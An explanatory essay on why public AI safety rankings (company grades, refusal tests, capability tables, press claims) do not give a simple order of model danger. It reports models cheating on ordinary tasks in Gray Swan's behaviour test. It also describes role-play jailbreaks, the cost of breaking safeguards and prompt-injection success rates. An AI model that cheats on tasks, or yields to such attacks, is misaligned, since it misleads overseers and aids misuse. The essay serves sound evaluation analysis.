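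A better-behaved model isn't always safer than its predecessors. The Los Angeles Times quotes Anthropic calling Mythos Preview its "best-aligned model", meaning the one that best follows human values and intentions, while conceding that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk". Both can be true. Suppose an older model does something harmful in two of every 100,000 tasks, causing an average of $1,000 in damage each time, and a newer, more capable model does so in only one, causing an average of $10,000. The newer model misbehaves half as often but causes five times as much damage overall.

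Most public rankings cover only one of the four parts, or none directly:

| Kind of ranking | What it measures | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Company grades | Safety practices and promises | Company A takes more precautions than company B |
| Refusal tests | Safeguards | Model A is easier to misuse than model B |
| Capability tables | Ability | Model A is better than model B at the tested tasks |
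| Behaviour tests | Behaviour | Model A cheats more often than model B |
| Press superlatives | Whatever the developer announced | Usually nothing about model B |

### Grades for companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. For the July edition, seven outside experts reviewed evidence collected up to 3 June, and each graded the domains that matched their expertise. Grades ran from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and the experts could decide how to weight the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the grades in each domain, then averaged the six domains.

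| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

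None of the domains ranks models by ability. The risk assessment grade depends partly on whether a company tested for dangerous capabilities, how openly it described its elicitation and whether it let outsiders test the model before release. A company that finds and publishes an alarming ability can therefore earn a better grade than one that never tested for it. Some indicators, such as the quality of a company's whistleblowing policy or whether it answered the institute's survey, have even less to do with any particular model. For the first time, xAI did not answer the survey, which could lower its grade without any change in its Grok models.

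Anthropic ranked first in the Future of Life Institute's index while it had one of the most capable hacking models of the time. The institute describes that model, Mythos, as finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits for them without human guidance, sometimes for less than $50 a run. DeepSeek received an F but had no model among the ten most capable when the institute chose the companies. High grades and capable models may often go together, because the companies with the strongest models tend to have more money for safety work and more dangerous abilities to test for. If so, assuming that the companies with the lowest grades have the most dangerous models would get the order of ability roughly backwards.

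A good ranking also doesn't mean that a company's precautions are adequate. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found all four of the highest-ranked companies had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development. Each grade covers a whole company, so OpenAI's C applies to both its strongest model and its cheapest one. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform.

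NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which came last, objected that the index doesn't suit its way of developing models. Mistral lets people download and modify its models, so it can't monitor every user the way a company with a closed service can. That may explain part of its low grade, but the missing precautions are no less important, because someone who downloads a model can also remove its safeguards.

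*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scores only companies' written policies. It rates twelve policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve policies would score 54 percent.

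These scores measure whether a commitment appears in the document, not whether the company keeps it. For example, Anthropic scored 75 percent on having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, and the median company scored zero. Such an executive might make better decisions about a dangerous model, but appointing one doesn't change what the model can do. The scores also date from December 2025, before Anthropic and Google DeepMind revised their policies.

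Both rankings put Anthropic first, but they aren't independent. The Future of Life Institute graded safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, though the Institute's own experts did the scoring. The rankings' agreement is fairly good evidence that Anthropic had the most detailed written policy, but it isn't evidence about whether Claude is more or less dangerous than GPT or Gemini.

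### Refusal tests

Refusal tests do examine individual models. *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) tested ten commercial models with 200 of its own prompts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and 180 from FORTRESS, a Scale AI benchmark. The researchers sent each prompt directly, in disguised text, and inside a nested role-play meant to get around the model's refusals. Two raters judged whether each response was safe.

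Depending on the method, Claude Opus 4 gave unsafe responses to 2–28 percent of the prompts and Mistral Small to 89–96 percent. That gap is far too large to be due to chance. Other models were harder to rank because the gap between them depended on the method. Llama 4 Maverick gave unsafe responses to 17 percent of direct requests and GPT-4.1 to 27 percent, but with the role-play, which takes an attacker only modest effort, the figures were 86 and 84 percent.

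Kumar and colleagues describe the models as comparable in capability, but their experiment measured compliance. It didn't establish whether an unsafe answer would help anyone make a weapon. Enkrypt AI, the security company that employs all five researchers, presents the work as *A red team study on CBRN capabilities among frontier models*. A reader who saw only that title might conclude that Mistral Small knew more about weapons than Claude Opus 4.

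A model that refuses less may be less able to help:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests it answers | 90% | 20% |
| Answers that would work | 5% | 60% |
| Working answers per 100 requests | 4.5 | 12 |
| Working answers per 100 requests if the attacker gets round all refusals | 5 | 60 |

In this invented example, A looks much worse than B in a refusal test, but B gives more than twice as much useful help. If an attacker can get past both models' refusals, B gives twelve times as much.

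FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ranks safeguards by how much an attacker would have to spend to get round them reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test of four models under identical conditions, covering help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost under $300 to break, while those on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held.

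The price of getting past a model's safeguards is more informative than a refusal rate because readers can compare it with what an attacker could afford. A ranking also has to account for the model's ability. Sol scored slightly higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro on SecureBio's virology test, so it might be a little more useful to someone who could get past its safeguards. Gemini would be more dangerous in the hands of an attacker with only $300.

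Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* tests 54 models for chemical and biological misuse and reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, the figure for chemical weapons was 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon. Astra's safeguards are better by this measure, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, 50 of them would break Astra's safeguards about half the time and Neon's about 95 percent of the time. A developer that quickly banned suspicious users could keep an attacker from making that many attempts, but a test of the model alone would not measure this protection.

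Refusal rankings also depend on the prompts. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* reports that 40 percent of models refused more than four-fifths of the harmful biology questions in one set, but only 15 percent refused that many in another. Rankings can go out of date within a day. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, models' scores change from one day to the next, which suggests that developers keep adjusting their safeguards.

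A model could also top a refusal ranking by refusing everything, including a student's question about vaccines. FORTRESS pairs its harmful prompts with harmless versions to detect this. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models. It recommends that companies use shared benchmarks and report how often their safeguards block harmless requests.

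### Capability tables

Outside testers' capability tables come closer to supporting a comparison between two models. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened network in every run and GPT-5.6 Sol solved it in none, so Astra is the better attacker on networks of that kind. But AISI ran Astra with its cyber safeguards off, and ordinary customers get the model with them on. The result shows which model has more dangerous skills, but not which one criminals could do more damage with today.

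General capability tables are a weaker guide. In November, thezvi reported in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were tied on Epoch's index, while Astra was three points behind on Artificial Analysis's index. Neither result indicates which model is better at hacking or biology, because both indexes combine many skills.

Models can also differ much more in how often they refuse than in what they are able to do. In chemistry, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* found little variation between models in knowledge relevant to weapons. Yet 30 percent of the models refused more than four-fifths of the harmful chemistry questions, and 25 percent refused fewer than two-fifths. A ranking by chemical knowledge would therefore mostly separate models that are nearly equal. Someone worried about chemical weapons would learn more from a ranking by refusals, provided that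 attackers couldn't easily get round them.

### Superlatives in the press

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, a column in the Los Angeles Times went further than the tests supported by claiming that the model could hack "just about any computer system, no matter how secure", within days or even hours. The first version AISI tested failed in most of its runs even on a weakly defended network.

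The column also treated Anthropic as the first company with such a model, though only slightly ahead of its competitors. Withholding a model isn't good evidence of a lead, because the decision depends on the company's caution as well as on the model. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards that spring, although it completed AISI's network as often as the first version of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld.

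GPT-6 Astra attracted similar claims in September. A headline in TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* called it "so powerful that we may never fully understand it". OpenAI had announced that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity on its own scale. Anthropic has no cyber threshold and Google DeepMind uses a different one, so the Critical rating doesn't show whether Astra is ahead of their models.

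Coverage of Astra also mixed different aspects of danger. Rediff reported the Critical label, which concerns ability, and OpenAI's decision to limit the most advanced cyber features to vetted users, which concerns access. It also covered a dispute about oversight. Most models reason in text that safety staff can read, but according to some reports Astra reasons partly through internal calculations that produce no readable text. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, called this "the single worst development for AI security and safety to date". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the reporting was confused and the change was more limited than some had implied.

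If Greenblatt is right, people will find it harder to notice when Astra misbehaves. That would be a good reason for concern, but it isn't evidence that Astra misbehaves more than other models. The technology writer Jon Stokes was more careful in The Blaze's *OpenAI's newest model is all techies want* (2026). He thought all these models had significant cyber capabilities, but that whether they increase the risk depends on many factors, including their safeguards.

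### The charge of marketing

Some critics think alarming announcements are partly advertising. BBC reporters Liv McMahon and Joe Tidy, quoted in The Week, wrote that exploiting a "mix of fear and excitement" about AI had become a hallmark of the industry's marketing. They thought too little was known about Mythos to tell whether the hopes and fears were justified or mostly hype. The suspicion is reasonable, since a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling investors and customers that it is very good.

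Outsiders have since confirmed large gains. AISI found Mythos Preview far better at expert hacking tasks than models from a year earlier, and Irregular found a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. Government agencies have also taken some of the companies' findings seriously. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptography standards in December 2026, after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

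This evidence makes it implausible that the companies invented the danger, but it doesn't rule out exaggeration and does little to support the superlatives. A company can have a commercial motive for publishing a true finding, and that finding may not show whether a rival's model is just as capable. McMahon and Tidy's doubt was more reasonable in April, when outsiders had tested Mythos very little, than it would be now.

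### Why two models may have no overall order

Suppose that good tests under equal conditions give two models these scores for ability:

| | Cyber | Biology | Average at equal weights | Average if biology counts for 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 50 | 70 | 62 |
| Model B | 60 | 75 | 67.5 | 70.5 |

A leads if both dangers count equally, and B leads if biology gets 70 percent of the weight. If *w* is the weight on biology, A's average is 90 − 40*w* and B's is 60 + 15*w*. The two are equal when *w* is about 0.55, so a small change in the weight can reverse the order. More testing wouldn't settle which weight to use, because people disagree about values and about which attacks are likely.

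The choice of test can change the ranking, just as the choice of weights can. If the testers switched to a harder cyber test that halved both cyber scores, A would score 45 and B 30. At equal weights, B would now lead by 52.5 to 47.5, even though neither model had changed and A was still better at hacking. Points on a cyber test and points on a biology test have no common unit, so even equal weights involve an unstated decision about how many points of one are worth a point of the other.

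A model ranks first under every weighting only if it scores at least as high as every other model in every area and higher in at least one. A third model with 95 in cyber and 80 in biology would rank above both A and B under any weighting. Such clear leads probably occur mostly between models of different generations.

Real test results also give no single ranking of models by behaviour. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes two of Gray Swan's tests. One measures how often a model cheats on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, cheating in 0.8 percent of runs, and OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. The other measures how vulnerable a model is to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3 percent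 of the time within 15 attempts. A company worried about cheating would choose Astra, while one whose model read many untrusted web pages might choose Argon.

Gray Swan is also releasing 12 new benchmarks that it developed with Nvidia, which could raise doubts about its independence. But the partnership doesn't seem to have biased its results in Nvidia's favor, since it reported that an Nvidia model was the most vulnerable of all to prompt injection, at 94.3 percent.

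Comparing all four parts of danger makes a clear order even rarer. GPT-6.2 Astra is far more capable than GLM-5.2, the open model from Z.ai, but GLM-5.2 is more worrying in other ways:

| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ability in cyberattacks | Solved AISI's hardened network in 12 of 12 runs | Never completed AISI's easier network |
| Safeguards | One attempt breaks the chemical safeguards 1.4% of the time | Users can remove them |
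| Access | Through OpenAI, which can ban users | Anyone can download it |
| Behaviour | Cheated least in Gray Swan's test | A Z.ai model was among the worst in the same test |

If someone stole Astra or got past its safeguards, it would be the more dangerous model for attacking a well-defended research laboratory. GLM-5.2 may already be good enough for the many criminals who attack poorly defended small businesses, and nobody can revoke their access to it.
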